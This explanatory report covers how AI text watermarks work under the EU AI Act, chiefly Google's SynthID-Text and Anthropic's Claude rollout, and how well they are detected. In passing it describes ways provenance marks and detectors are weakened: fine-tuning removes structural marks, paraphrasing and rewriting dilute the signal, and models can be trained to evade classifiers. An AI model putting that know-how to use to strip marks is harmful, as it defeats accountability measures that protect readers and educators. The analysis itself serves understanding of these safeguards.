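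A company that doesn't sign the Code has more choice of methods. It could rely on a single technique for images if that technique had all four qualities the law requires. It could also argue that watermarking short answers isn't technically feasible, but it can't simply cite the Code's 200-token limit as a commitment it has met. The European Commission warns that a non-signatory may need to compare its measures with the Code's and identify any gaps, so the Code is likely to be the standard even for companies that rejected it.

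A company outside the EU that doesn't offer its system there can still have duties under the law if people in the EU use the output. But the guidelines exclude incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use. If a student in the EU gets round a block to reach a chatbot that isn't offered there, that use alone probably doesn't oblige the chatbot's maker to mark the answer.

When a company builds a product on a non-signatory's model, the duty to mark content falls on the provider of the finished system, as Conventus Law's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains. If a French firm trains a DeepSeek model further on school textbooks and sells it as a study assistant under its own name, the firm must mark what the assistant writes, even though DeepSeek never signed the Code.

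### Open-weight models

This arrangement does not cover a student who downloads the same model and runs it at home. The kind of watermark that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI use comes from the program that picks each token, which is separate from the model's weights. A company controls that program on its own servers, but a student running the model at home can use one that picks tokens in the ordinary way, so the text never has a watermark to remove.

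Some signatories also publish models with downloadable weights. Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere have both signed the provider part of the Code, and Puccetti's table of widely used chat services lists models from each as downloadable. Their promises can cover the services they run, but not what other people do with downloaded copies.

The Code makes allowances for open-source models and systems. Signatories don't have to forbid the removal of metadata marks from these, as long as the documentation includes a warning. They are also exempt from keeping the signing key secret where secrecy is impossible, for example when the software runs on a user's own machine. Anyone who extracted the key from such software could use it to sign false notes. Model developers can sign the Code voluntarily, and it encourages them to build in watermarking, but it doesn't commit anyone to structural marking.

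Puccetti recommends structural marking for open-weight models because the mark would remain even if someone replaced the program that picks the tokens. One approach is to train the model on some watermarked text, so that its own output carries a faint version of the watermark. Sander and colleagues (2024) called such models "radioactive" and found the effect statistically detectable when as little as 5% of the training data was marked, while another group needed only 1%.

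GaussMark, which Block and colleagues presented in 2025, requires no training. It adds small random numbers, which serve as the key, to some of the model's weights. The change is slight, but it shifts the model's output in a way that someone who knows the numbers can test for. According to Puccetti, the altered models wrote as well as the originals or better.

Both approaches leave a weaker signal than an ordinary watermark, because changing the weights gives less control over each word than intervening when the program picks it, so a detector needs a longer text. Several structural methods also require access to the model to detect the mark, whereas most watermark detectors need only the key and the program that splits text into tokens.

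Once the mark is in a text, Puccetti rates it about as resistant to editing as a watermark, so changing a moderate number of words will weaken it. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training that people routinely use to adapt a model to a new task, can remove the mark from the model itself. Puccetti notes that this takes powerful hardware that the average user may not have. That is a limited safeguard, because one person with the hardware can fine-tune the model and publish the result for everyone else to download.

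Classifiers are the remaining option for text that never had a mark. They too are weaker against open-weight models, since anyone can train such a model to evade them, as Pedrotti and colleagues showed in 2025. Developers also cannot add a structural mark to copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Puccetti still opposes restricting open-weight models as a solution, citing their value for research and wider access to AI.

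## Google's Gemini: how the published method works and how it was tested

Google began watermarking text in May 2024, more than two years before Article 50(2) applied. Later that year, Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, published the mathematics and code for its method, SynthID-Text, so anyone can study it. Anthropic based its own watermark on SynthID-Text, so versions of the same calculation now mark both Gemini's and Claude's answers.

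### From a lecture to a product

Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing specialist spending a year at OpenAI, described the basic idea to students at the University of Texas at Austin in November 2022. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, he proposed replacing the random numbers that normally decide between tokens with the output of a pseudorandom function, which only a key holder can reproduce.

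The function also gives a score to every short run of tokens. When several tokens are equally likely, the program picks the one that completes the run with the highest score. OpenAI could later add up the scores in a text and find the total suspiciously high. The full version, which Aaronson's *Theory and AI Alignment* calls the Gumbel Softmax Scheme, also handles tokens with unequal probabilities.

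An OpenAI engineer had already built a prototype, which needed a few hundred tokens to give a reasonable signal. Aaronson also explained why OpenAI might not want to store all its model's text and search it instead of watermarking it. A search could reveal how other people had used the model. It would also be hard to distinguish text that only the model would have written from text anyone might write, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers.

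He mentioned academic plagiarism as one use for the tool. An audience member asked him to delay it until May 2026, after graduation. OpenAI announced its watermark five months after that date.

In January 2023, a team at the University of Maryland proposed the kind of watermark used in the earlier medical answer example, which changes the probabilities themselves. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) calls the favoured half of the vocabulary the green list and the other half the red list. In the strict version, the model may write only green tokens. A person who doesn't know the lists has a one in 65,536 chance of writing 16 green tokens in a row.

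The strict version damages the text, because "Obama" may be on the red list when the model has just written "Barack". The team's main proposal therefore raises the scores of green tokens without banning red ones. At the strength they tested, a green token tied with a red one at 50% each rises to 88%, while a red token with a probability of 99.9% stays above 99%.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues had a model write about 500 watermarked continuations of news articles, each 200 tokens long. Their detector identified 98.4% of them at a threshold that should wrongly flag three in 100,000 unwatermarked texts. Most of the passages it missed were ones where the model had few plausible choices for the next word, typically because it was reproducing memorised text.

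SynthID-Text combines a keyed choice like Aaronson's with a new way of picking the winning word. According to the trade publication PPC Land, Sumanth Dathathri, Abigail See and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in the journal *Nature* on 23 October 2024. The same day, Hugging Face announced in *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024) that the method would be part of a widely used software library, so that developers could watermark text from models they run themselves.

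### What Google marks

The watermark was already running in Google's chatbot by then. On 14 May 2024, Google DeepMind announced in *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* that it was extending SynthID, its family of watermarks, to text in the Gemini app and website.

Gemini also writes text for other companies' products, which connect to it through an API (an interface between programs). In 2024 this text was apparently unmarked. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash through the API and found no evidence of SynthID-Text. This agreed with what Google said at the time.

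The situation in 2026 is less clear. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the maker of a small EU-based game asked whether the API's text carried a mark, because they are a provider under the AI Act and wanted to rely on Google's watermark. The first person to reply said that the text had no watermark and that Google had no plans to add one. On 19 August, after checking with "the team", the same person wrote that the text was watermarked, including text from Google AI Studio and Antigravity, two of Google's tools for developers.

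Other developers then asked when the marking had started and which models it covered. According to a later reply, Google doesn't publish activation dates for individual models. The reply implied that the watermark exists by explaining that the public has no tool for checking it, but didn't explicitly confirm it again.

Text from the Gemini app has therefore carried a watermark since May 2024. Text from the API has carried one since August 2026 at the latest, though the exact date is unpublished. On 24 July, a few weeks before the forum exchange, Massin (2026) announced in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* that Google was signing the code, which commits it to marking its output.

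### How SynthID-Text picks a word

SynthID-Text doesn't alter the model. It takes over once the model has calculated the probabilities of the next token and the program has discarded the least likely candidates. The procedure then has five steps, which *MirrorMark* (2026), a paper on a related watermark, also sets out:

1. The program combines the key with the last few tokens of the text to produce a seed, the starting value for a random-looking calculation. The default in Google's *SynthID*, a guide for developers, is a run of five tokens, which means the candidate and the four tokens before it.
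2. From the seed, the program gives every token in the vocabulary a score for each round of a tournament. In the usual version the score is 0 or 1, with an equal chance of either.
3. It draws a set of candidates according to the model's own probabilities. A likely word may appear several times in the draw.
4. The candidates meet in pairs. The one with the higher score for that round goes through, and a random choice settles any tie.
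5. The program writes the last remaining candidate and starts again for the next token.

Suppose a model has written "The weather today was cold and" and gives "overcast" a probability of 50%, "grey" 30% and "damp" 20%. The tournament has three rounds, and the key and the preceding four tokens happen to produce these scores:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| overcast | 0 | 1 | 1 |
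| grey | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| damp | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Three rounds need eight candidates. The program draws "overcast" four times, "grey" three times and "damp" once, and pairs them at random. In the first round, "grey" beats "overcast" in one match and "damp" beats "overcast" in another. The other two matches pair "overcast" with "overcast" and "grey" with "grey", so one copy of each advances.

In the second round, "grey" beats "damp". The other match, between "overcast" and "grey", is a tie because both words score 1, and the program picks "overcast" at random. In the final, "overcast" scores 1 and "grey" scores 0, so the program writes "overcast", whose three scores are 0, 1 and 1.

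The number of candidates doubles with each round. Ten rounds would need 1,024 candidates and thirty rounds more than a billion, so software doesn't have to draw them one by one. It can calculate the effect of each round directly:

new probability = old probability × (1 + the token's score − the average score)

The average here covers all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities, and is 0.5 in the first round of the example. "Overcast", with a score of 0, falls from 50% to 25%, while "grey" rises from 30% to 45% and "damp" from 20% to 30%. After all three rounds, "overcast" has a 54% chance, "grey" 39% and "damp" 6%. The program can then pick one word using these probabilities.

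To check a text later, the detector recalculates each token's scores from the key and the four tokens before it, then averages them. The average is about 0.5 for text written without the key, and higher for watermarked text because tokens with high scores won more of the matches.

Google also supplies a detector trained on examples of watermarked and unwatermarked text. It classifies text as watermarked, not watermarked or uncertain, and whoever runs it sets the two thresholds between these categories. *TextSeal* (2026), which presents another watermark, tests SynthID-Text without this detector because the detector's results depend on its training texts. The paper instead uses a score based on the plain arithmetic, since a false positive in a legal setting can amount to a wrongful accusation.

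### Why the watermark can leave the odds unchanged

In the weather example, the watermark cut the chance of "damp" from 20% to 6%, but a different key could have raised it. In its normal setting, SynthID-Text is "non-distortionary", which means that these changes cancel out exactly when averaged over all possible keys. Li Xiang called this property "unbiased" in textGrain.

The formula for one round shows why the changes cancel. Over all keys, a token's own score averages 0.5, and so does the weighted average of all the scores. The expression in brackets therefore averages 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the token's probability is unchanged on average. Each round's scores are independent of the previous round's, so the same argument applies to every round. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates the SynthID-Text paper's theorems that prove this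 for one round and for any number of rounds.

The result also follows from counting the possible draws. Suppose the model gives one word a 90% chance and another 10%, and the program draws two candidates. Both will be the likelier word 81% of the time, and both will be the less likely word 1% of the time. In the remaining 18% of cases, the program draws one of each, and each word wins half of those matches when averaged over all keys. The likelier word therefore appears 81% + 9% = 90% of the time, the same as its original probability.

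The green-list scheme has no such guarantee. At the strength Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested, the likelier word's chance would fall from 90% to about 83%, averaged over all possible lists. This is because a 90% chance can't rise much when that word is on the green list, but it can fall a lot when only its rival is.

The guarantee for SynthID-Text depends on each match having only two candidates. With three, the likelier word's probability would fall to about 88%. SynthID-Text also has a "distortionary" setting, which gives up the guarantee for a stronger signal (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026, *Watermarks Without Verification*).

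In practice, a company may use a single key for millions of answers. Because each new run of four tokens produces new scores, the overall effect on a text is much the same as if the key kept changing.

This breaks down when a phrase repeats. If an essay uses "one of the most" five times, the same scores apply and favor the same next word each time. The software therefore doesn't watermark a token when the run of tokens before it has appeared recently. Google presents this rule as a way to improve detection, but the theorem that extends the guarantee from single tokens to whole texts also assumes that the program skips repeated runs.

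Using one key also makes answers to the same question more alike. If thirty students ask for an essay on friendship, each essay on its own is as varied as it would be without the watermark, but the thirty will resemble each other more. Nemecek and colleagues describe this as a loss of diversity across responses, which software can reduce by varying the seed.

### How length and freedom of choice affect detection

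A tournament with one round and two candidates is simple enough to work out by hand, and it shows why some texts are much easier to detect than others.

Let *c* be the probability that both candidates are the same token. If they are the same, the key has nothing to decide, and the written token scores 0 or 1 with equal chance. Its expected score is 0.5. If the candidates differ, the winner scores 1 unless both of them have 0, which happens a quarter of the time. Its expected score is then 0.75. Putting the two cases together gives:

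expected score = 0.5*c* + 0.75(1 − *c*) = 0.5 + 0.25(1 − *c*)

Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) stated the same formula in *Watermarking* and simulated this one-round tournament. The measured effect was within 0.003 of the prediction.

When the model has two equally likely words to choose from, *c* is 0.5 and the expected score is 0.625. In a text of 200 such tokens without a watermark, about 100 would score 1 by chance. To keep false positives to 1%, a detector has to require at least 117 tokens scoring 1. A watermarked text has 125 on average and reaches 117 about 89% of the time.

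Suppose instead that the model gives one word a probability of 97.5% and another 2.5%. The two draws will be the same word about 95% of the time, so *c* is 0.95 and the expected score is only 0.5125. A watermarked text of 200 tokens will average between 102 and 103 tokens that score 1. It reaches 117 only about 2% of the time, hardly more often than an unwatermarked text does.

The same calculation gives the detection rates for other lengths. The false positive rate is about 1% in every row, and the middle column shows the rates when the most likely word has a probability of about 89%.

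| Length | *c* = 0.5 | *c* = 0.8 | *c* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 26% | 4% | 1% |
| 100 tokens | 58% | 10% | 2% |
| 200 tokens | 89% | 18% | 2% |
| 400 tokens | over 99% | 36% | 3% |

A longer text helps because the watermark's contribution grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number. For the same reason, a signal half as strong needs four times as much text. Delbianco and colleagues found roughly this factor when they compared two kinds of simulated text, one with half the signal of the other. At *c* = 0.95, the signal is a tenth as strong as at *c* = 0.5, so a detector would need a hundred times as many tokens, or about 15,000 words, to reach 89% again.

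Length alone is therefore a poor guide to how reliable a result is. In the same simulation, Delbianco and colleagues tested texts of 1,600 tokens, 15% of which had been replaced. Their detector returned "inconclusive" for 5% of the texts with more freedom of word choice and 52% of those with less.

Google DeepMind says SynthID-Text works best on essays, theatre scripts and variations on an email, because such texts can be long and varied. It says the method works less well when a model is asked to name the capital of France or recite a Wordsworth poem, which leaves little choice of words. Raschka, in *How Claude’s Text Watermarking Works*, suggests that a well-trained model asked for the capital of Germany might give "Berlin" a probability of 99.999999%. The expected score of that token is 0.5 to eight decimal places, so it doesn't help the detector tell whether the text is watermarked.

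The same applies to worked sums and to most computer code, although comments and newly chosen names give the model more choice. Predictable passages also make the rest of a text harder to check. A text of 100 tokens with *c* = 0.5 has a 58% chance of detection. If the model adds 100 tokens of quotations, dates and formulas that allow no choice, the chance falls to about 28%, because the added tokens contribute random variation but no signal. An AI-generated history essay full of quotations may therefore be harder to recognise than a shorter one without them.

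Additional rounds give the detector more scores for each token, but each round adds less than the one before. Between two equally likely words, the expected score is 0.625 in the first round. That round may already have tilted the odds to 75% against 25%, which leaves less choice in the second round and lowers its expected score to about 0.609. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) explains that SynthID-Text can account for this by giving later rounds less weight in the average.

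With enough rounds, the key almost completely determines the word, which is how Anthropic describes its own version. More rounds don't help when the model has only one possible next word. If all the candidates are "Berlin", "Berlin" wins every match, whatever its scores.

### What the tests of 2024 found

Google DeepMind's best-known test measured the quality of the writing, not how well the detector worked. The *Nature* paper reports a comparison of nearly 20 million Gemini responses, some watermarked and some not, which users could rate with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. According to PPC Land, neither the thumbs-up rate nor the thumbs-down rate differed significantly between the two groups.

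The number of responses makes this good evidence that the watermark didn't cause any large or frequent fault. It is weaker evidence about subtle effects, because a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a crude measure. Someone who gets a recipe that works may give it a thumbs-up even if the wording is slightly dull.

The test also used the non-distortionary setting, which mathematically guarantees that a single response is, on average, as good as one without the watermark. The test therefore mainly checked that Google's software worked as the theory predicts and that reusing the same key caused no noticeable harm. Nemecek and colleagues add that Google ran the test itself and published only the overall results. Nobody outside the company can repeat it, because Gemini's users can't turn the watermark off to compare responses with and without it.

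The paper also used human raters. According to Nemecek and colleagues' summary, the raters found watermarked text no worse than ordinary text. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the words in a text, was also no worse. Raters asked to judge the writing may notice faults that a user in a hurry would ignore, so their ratings cover some of what the live test could miss.

As the one-round example suggests, the 2024 paper reported that the watermark was easier to detect in longer texts and in texts where the model had more freedom to choose its words. Editing and paraphrasing made it harder to detect.

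These results are for the Gemini models of 2024. A newer model may put more probability on a single next word, which would weaken the signal from the same watermark. The live test can't show whether this has happened.

### An independent evaluation in 2026

In September 2026, Nemecek and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University published their own evaluation. They applied Google's published software, in the non-distortionary setting, to two open-weight models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, because they couldn't test Gemini or Claude directly.

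The researchers gave each model 500 open-ended questions and produced three answers to each. Two answers started from the same random seed, one with the watermark and one without. The third had no watermark and started from a different seed, to show how much two unwatermarked answers differ. The researchers repeated the procedure with 364 programming problems, producing ten samples of each kind per problem, and ran the programs to see whether they worked.

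| | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in perplexity with the watermark | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| Change in perplexity with a different seed | 0.0% | +1.5% |
| Watermarked programs that worked | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Unwatermarked programs that worked | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Detection rate for prose, 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Detection rate for prose, 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |

For prose, the watermark made no more difference than changing the random seed. In a blind comparison of watermarked and unwatermarked answers, a language model rated most pairs as ties. Counting each tie as half a win, the watermarked answer won 50.1% of the time for Gemma and 51.5% for Llama. These results support the 2024 findings, although the test used a machine judge and only English questions.

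The results for code were less uniform. The watermark had no measurable effect on Gemma's code, but with Llama about three fewer programs in a hundred worked, a drop too large to put down to chance. Changing the seed had no comparable effect. On average over all keys, the watermark shouldn't favour wrong code over right, so it isn't obvious why only Llama lost accuracy.

The detector could barely tell watermarked code from unwatermarked code. Given one program of each kind, it scored the watermarked one higher only 55% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For prose, the figure was 78% to 82%. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark. Most samples were also short, and fewer than 1% of Gemma's programs reached 200 tokens.

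Detection rates were much lower for prose than in the one-round example, at the same false positive rate of 1%. At 200 tokens, the length at which the Code of Practice starts to require a watermark, the detector missed about six texts in ten. Many tokens in real prose are almost determined by the ones before them, so the model has far fewer than 200 open choices in a 200-token text.

Doubling the length also helped less than it would if every text allowed the same freedom of word choice. In that case, a detector that caught 39% at 200 tokens should catch about 71% at 400, but Nemecek and colleagues measured 56% to 59%. This is probably because the answers varied widely in how much choice they left the model. Some allow many wordings and can be detected from relatively few tokens, while others consist largely of facts and fixed phrases and remain hard to detect at twice the length.

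The results also look poor compared with the 98.4% that Kirchenbauer and colleagues reported for 200 tokens in 2023, at a far stricter threshold. The comparison is rough because the models and texts were different. But some of the gap is probably because SynthID-Text leaves the average probabilities unchanged, while the green-list scheme can shift the odds much further.

Gemini's own detection rate could be higher. Nemecek and colleagues averaged the scores without weighting the rounds and didn't use Google's trained detector, which may detect the watermark more reliably in the same text. Google may also run its watermark at a different strength. When their paper appeared, Google had not disclosed its settings or how it calibrates the detector for Gemini's text.

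## Anthropic's Claude: marking worldwide, and the dispute over quality and proofreading

Google had watermarked Gemini's text for two years without attracting much attention. When Anthropic announced a version of the same method for Claude in August 2026, thousands of people argued about it online within days, and some cancelled their subscriptions.

### From a support page to 19 models

Anthropic first set out its plans on a support page. Keverenge (2026) summarised them on 11 August in *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text*. Under these plans, every Claude model launched from 2 August would mark its text worldwide from the first day, and older models would follow.

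Anthropic promised a watermark that readers couldn't perceive and that "doesn't change the meaning, quality, or readability" of an answer, but it didn't explain the method. John Gruber mocked the omission the same day in *Anthropic Posts ‘How Claude Marks AI-Generated Content’* (2026), published on his technology site, Daring Fireball. He guessed that Anthropic would insert invisible characters in the text, because he couldn't think of another way to mark it without changing the words.

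On 14 August, Anthropic published its explanation of how a key determines the choice between equally suitable words. The explanation did little to calm the critics. According to Nemecek and colleagues, a tool advertised as removing the watermark collected more than 10,000 endorsements on the programming site GitHub within a week of the announcement, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

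KIberblick's *Claude-Wasserzeichen nun für ältere Modelle* (2026) describes an email in which Anthropic told developers that four older models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, would watermark their text from 3 November. By 3 December, the day after the legal deadline for older systems, Anthropic listed 19 models with text watermarks, six of them with a caveat.

| | Claude models |
|---|---|
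| Watermarked, with no caveat | Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2; Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2; Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5; Sonnet 5 and 5.5; Haiku 5.5 |
| Watermark may be missing if a developer changes certain settings | Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6; Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6; Haiku 4.5 |

The settings are called temperature, top_p and top_k. Temperature controls how strongly the program favours likely tokens over unlikely ones, and the other two exclude the least likely candidates. At a temperature of zero, the program always takes the most likely token, so the key can't affect the choice. Anthropic doesn't explain why other changes also matter. KIberblick reports that Anthropic advises companies to leave all three settings alone if they rely on the watermark to comply with the law. A homework app built on Sonnet 4.5 could therefore produce unmarked essays if its developer had adjusted the temperature.

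Otherwise, the text carries the watermark whether a student uses the Claude app, Anthropic's API, or a cloud service from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, because Anthropic applies it at the level of the model.

### Why Anthropic marks text outside the EU

Anthropic watermarks Claude's text worldwide because it has not found a "durable way" of limiting the watermark to one region, though it is still looking at alternatives. Article 50(2) doesn't require a watermark on, for example, an essay that a student in Chicago writes for a teacher there. OpenAI, by contrast, is limiting ChatGPT's watermark to the EU and letting developers decide whether to switch it on in their own products, according to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*.

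Gruber didn't believe Anthropic's reason. In Gruber (2026), *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, he asked how a company preparing to go public at a reported value of $2 trillion could be unable to apply an EU rule only in the EU. He also wondered what Anthropic would do if another large market banned secret watermarks.

OpenAI's decision suggests that a company can limit a watermark by region in its own chatbot. Doing so is harder when the text passes through another business. If an American travel agency uses Claude to write to customers in Spain, Anthropic receives the request from the agency and may not know where the letter is going, yet the AI Act can apply to output that people use in the EU. Anthropic hasn't given this as its reason, but it would explain why checking the user's location might not be "durable". OpenAI leaves the choice to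 the developer in such cases.

For schools, this means an essay written with Claude carries a watermark in every country, while one written with ChatGPT carries it only in some.

### What the watermark records about users

Anthropic states that neither the watermark nor the key contains anything that could reveal a user, organisation or conversation. A detector can estimate only how likely it is that Claude helped write the text. The signed notes that Anthropic attaches to files don't identify the user either.

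The published version of SynthID-Text fits this description, because its detector returns only a score. But anonymity is a design choice. Nemecek and colleagues describe other watermarks that carry a short message, such as an account number. They also point out that a company could identify customers without a message, by giving each customer a different key and later checking which key matched. Nobody outside the company could tell the difference from the text alone, so neither Anthropic nor its critics can prove whether it traces users. An independent audit of the keys could settle this, but no auditor has access to them.

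Tracing everyone this way would probably be difficult. If Anthropic had a million keys and tested a text against each at a false positive rate of 1%, about 10,000 keys would match by chance. To reduce the risk of any false match to 1%, it would need a much stricter threshold, and a text would then have to be nearly six times as long to have an even chance of matching the right key. Separate keys for a few dozen large companies would be far easier to manage.

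The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026) quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, who had a different worry about people's right to "private thoughts free of a digital trail". But a provider can store conversations with or without a watermark, so the risk he describes depends mainly on the provider's rules for keeping data.

Anyone can check one of Anthropic's assurances by searching Claude's answers for hidden characters and seeing whether they use extra tokens. Nemecek and colleagues report that Anthropic's account has held up on this point.

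### Does the watermark make the writing worse?

Gruber considers it unacceptable for a writing tool to sacrifice "an iota" of clarity or quality to carry hidden clues about where a text came from. He accepts that a model can't search forever for the perfect word, because speed and low cost benefit the user, but he thinks the watermark gives the user no benefit.

He then argues that some loss is unavoidable because no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing. "He leaped at the chance" is close to "He jumped at the opportunity", but a careful writer would have a reason to prefer one. A watermark must sometimes make the model's best word less likely and a worse one more likely, so the text suffers "by definition". Jeff Jarvis, a journalism scholar quoted by 404 Media, accuses Anthropic of declaring "words fungible, language random, choice meaningless".

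Anthropic replies that the choice was already random and that only the source of the randomness has changed. It also reports finding no effect on content, creativity or readability in its internal tests.

Gruber's argument is correct for the watermark he describes, in which the key sorts words into green and red lists and the model is made more likely to choose green ones. On average, that scheme lowers the probability of a strongly preferred word. SynthID-Text in its normal setting doesn't, because the times when the key favours the preferred word offset the times when it favours another.

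Gruber takes a sentence that Google used to explain its watermark, "My favorite tropical fruits are mango and…", and asks whether it should end in "bananas" or "pineapple". Suppose the model gives "pineapple" a probability of 60% and "bananas" 40%. Without a watermark, a random number selects "bananas" in 40% of answers, for reasons unrelated to meaning. With the watermark, 40% of all possible keys lead to "bananas".

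Gruber complains that readers can no longer know whether a word was chosen because it was the best or because the key favoured it. Readers couldn't know whether a word was the best before watermarking either, because words were already drawn at random. His demand for the best word at every step is therefore an objection to random selection itself. A program that always chose the most likely word would come closer to what he wants, but it would leave no room for this kind of watermark. Chatbots generally avoid this method because longer texts tend to become repetitive.

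The mathematical guarantee covers more than any test could. If every possible answer is exactly as likely as before, averaged over all keys, then the average quality of the answers is also the same, whoever judges it and by whatever standard. Gruber dismisses Google's live test of Gemini, arguing that nobody clicks thumbs-down over a choice of fruit. He has a point about the test, but the case for SynthID-Text doesn't depend on it.

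However, it doesn't apply to individual texts. An essay may contain "bananas" where the ordinary draw would have produced "pineapple", and a reader may rightly find it worse for that, while other essays will be better because of such a change. Anthropic can say that the watermark has no tendency to make essays worse, but not that a given essay would have been just as good without it.

The guarantee also doesn't prevent the loss of variety that comes with using a single key, which can keep favouring the same word after a particular phrase. If Anthropic's key favours "bananas" after "fruits are mango and", someone who asks again hoping for pineapple may keep getting bananas.

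All of this also assumes that Anthropic uses the setting that leaves the odds unchanged. Its explanation fits that setting, but it hasn't published its configuration or the results of its internal tests. In the independent test on two open-weight models, the watermark affected prose no more than a new random seed did, but this is evidence about the method, not about Claude. To settle the question for Claude, Nemecek and colleagues want Anthropic to release pairs of answers produced with and without the watermark, which they say would be a small burden. Gruber, who was writing about a plan, also offers no comparison of watermarked and unwatermarked Claude texts.

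Kalina Bontcheva and Dino Pedreschi, a computer scientist at the University of Pisa, co-chaired the drafting of the Code of Practice. Both reject the charge that watermarking harms the quality of AI writing. According to Uuk, Pedreschi shares Bontcheva's view that quality suffers only in very short texts. This exception is puzzling if it refers to SynthID-Text, which guarantees that average quality is no worse at any length, even though short texts are hard to detect. It makes more sense if it refers to watermarks in general, because making fifty words reliably detectable would mean changing the model's word choices so much that readers might notice.

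In September 2026, Lasso Security's *The Provenance Tax* reported that SynthID-Text changed how some of the six models tested behaved when they used software tools or when someone tried to manipulate them.

Bitsplitting's *AI Can't Adulterate its Own Writing* replies to Gruber that the watermark acts while the model is still choosing its words, so there is no finished writing to damage. This doesn't rule out harm, since a green-list watermark also acts at that stage and makes the model more likely to choose certain words. The argument also doesn't apply when someone gives Claude a finished draft to correct.

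### Proofread text

The AI Act doesn't require a mark on standard editing, and the European Commission gives grammar correction as an example of such editing. Anthropic watermarks Claude's output regardless of the request. The Next Web's headline presents this as absurd, but it compares a visible label with a hidden watermark. People who read a proofread email won't see a label, and an article written by Claude carries the same hidden watermark as any other text it generates.

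Some commentators worry that a detector will treat a person's own work as Claude's. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned press officers that a release they had written themselves could carry an AI signature if they used Claude to tidy it. Gruber concluded that nobody could use Claude for proofreading again without risking that "the whole thing might be flagged". He also quoted the programmer James Padolsey, who argues that Anthropic has gone beyond the law's minimum and discarded distinctions the law tried to preserve.

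Padolsey is right that Anthropic does more than the law asks, but that isn't a breach, as the copyright research centre CREATe points out.

Anthropic responds that the watermark can exist only in words that Claude chooses. If someone asks Claude to correct only grammar and punctuation, the watermark can appear only in "the handful of corrections", which may be too few for it to be detected.

Both sides can be right because of how a language model corrects a text. The model writes the whole essay out again, one token at a time, rather than editing the draft in place, and the watermarking software runs throughout. Where the model is copying "The French Revolution began in 1789", each next word is almost certain, so the key has no effect. Even a mistake may leave little choice, since "he go to school every day" needs "goes" whatever the key. The proofread essay therefore contains almost no watermark,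 even though the software ran on all of it.

The one-round tournament described in the account of Google's method gives an idea of the scale. The example uses an essay of 800 tokens, about 600 words, and a detector with a false positive rate of about 1%. The middle column assumes that Claude has two equally likely words wherever it makes a choice. The right-hand column assumes that one word has a probability of about 89%, which leaves much less freedom.

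| What Claude did | Chance of detection, two equal words | Chance of detection, one word at 89% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 1% |
| Corrected 30 tokens | 2% | 1% |
| Rewrote 200 tokens | 27% | 5% |
| Rewrote 400 tokens | 88% | 17% |
| Chose all 800 tokens | over 99% | 68% |

These are calculations for a simplified watermark, not measurements of Claude's. They support Anthropic's position on correcting a few errors, where the risk barely differs from that of an essay Claude never saw. But a student can move to a higher-risk row of the table without intending to, because "fix the commas" and "make this read better" both sound like proofreading, and the second may replace half the words.

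People who write in a second language are more likely to need the second kind of help. CEPA cites a British Council estimate that roughly four people speak English as an additional language for every native speaker, and notes that a watermark doesn't show whether AI wrote a text or edited it. A native speaker who asks for a grammar check will usually get back nearly the same words, but someone whose draft needs new phrasing in every sentence may get back a text that a detector recognises, even if the ideas, evidence and structure are their own.

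The Scholarly Kitchen (2026) remarks that someone who wants to remove the watermark can't know beforehand how much rewriting it would take. A person who wants to avoid acquiring one faces the same uncertainty. Nemecek and colleagues found few published error rates for mixed human and AI text. A detector's false positive rate is normally calculated on text with no watermark, so it doesn't apply to an essay partly written by Claude. The Next Web noted in August that Anthropic had published no error rates of any kind, and Anthropic's support page still gave none in December.

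Anthropic could respect the distinction Padolsey wants to keep by sorting requests and switching the watermark off for proofreading. But if it mistook another kind of request for proofreading, it would fail to mark text that the law requires it to mark, and students would soon learn to paste in a few rough notes and ask for a "proofread" version. Marking everything avoids this loophole, but it also marks some text that the law doesn't require to be marked.

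A related fear is that quoting marked text will make the writing around it look AI-generated. Gruber reports that the writer Jeff Gamet wondered about this after copying a passage from Anthropic's website into an article. If Claude wrote the passage, the quotation could carry its watermark, but a few dozen marked tokens in a long article would have roughly the same effect as the 30 corrected tokens in the table. A detector might still find the watermark if someone tested the quotation alone and it was long enough.

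### Translated text

The European Commission's guidelines also exempt translation, but for watermarking, translation is much more like writing than proofreading. Anthropic confirms that Claude's translations carry the watermark, "because in this case every word is chosen by Claude".

Claude chooses all the words in a translation, whereas most of the words in a corrected draft are already there. When Claude translates a Polish sentence about a gloomy morning into English, it must keep the meaning, but it can choose between "gloomy", "dreary" and "bleak" and decide which clause comes first. The key can influence each of these choices. The signal may be weaker than in an essay that Claude wrote freely, because a faithful translator has fewer options, but it runs through the whole text.

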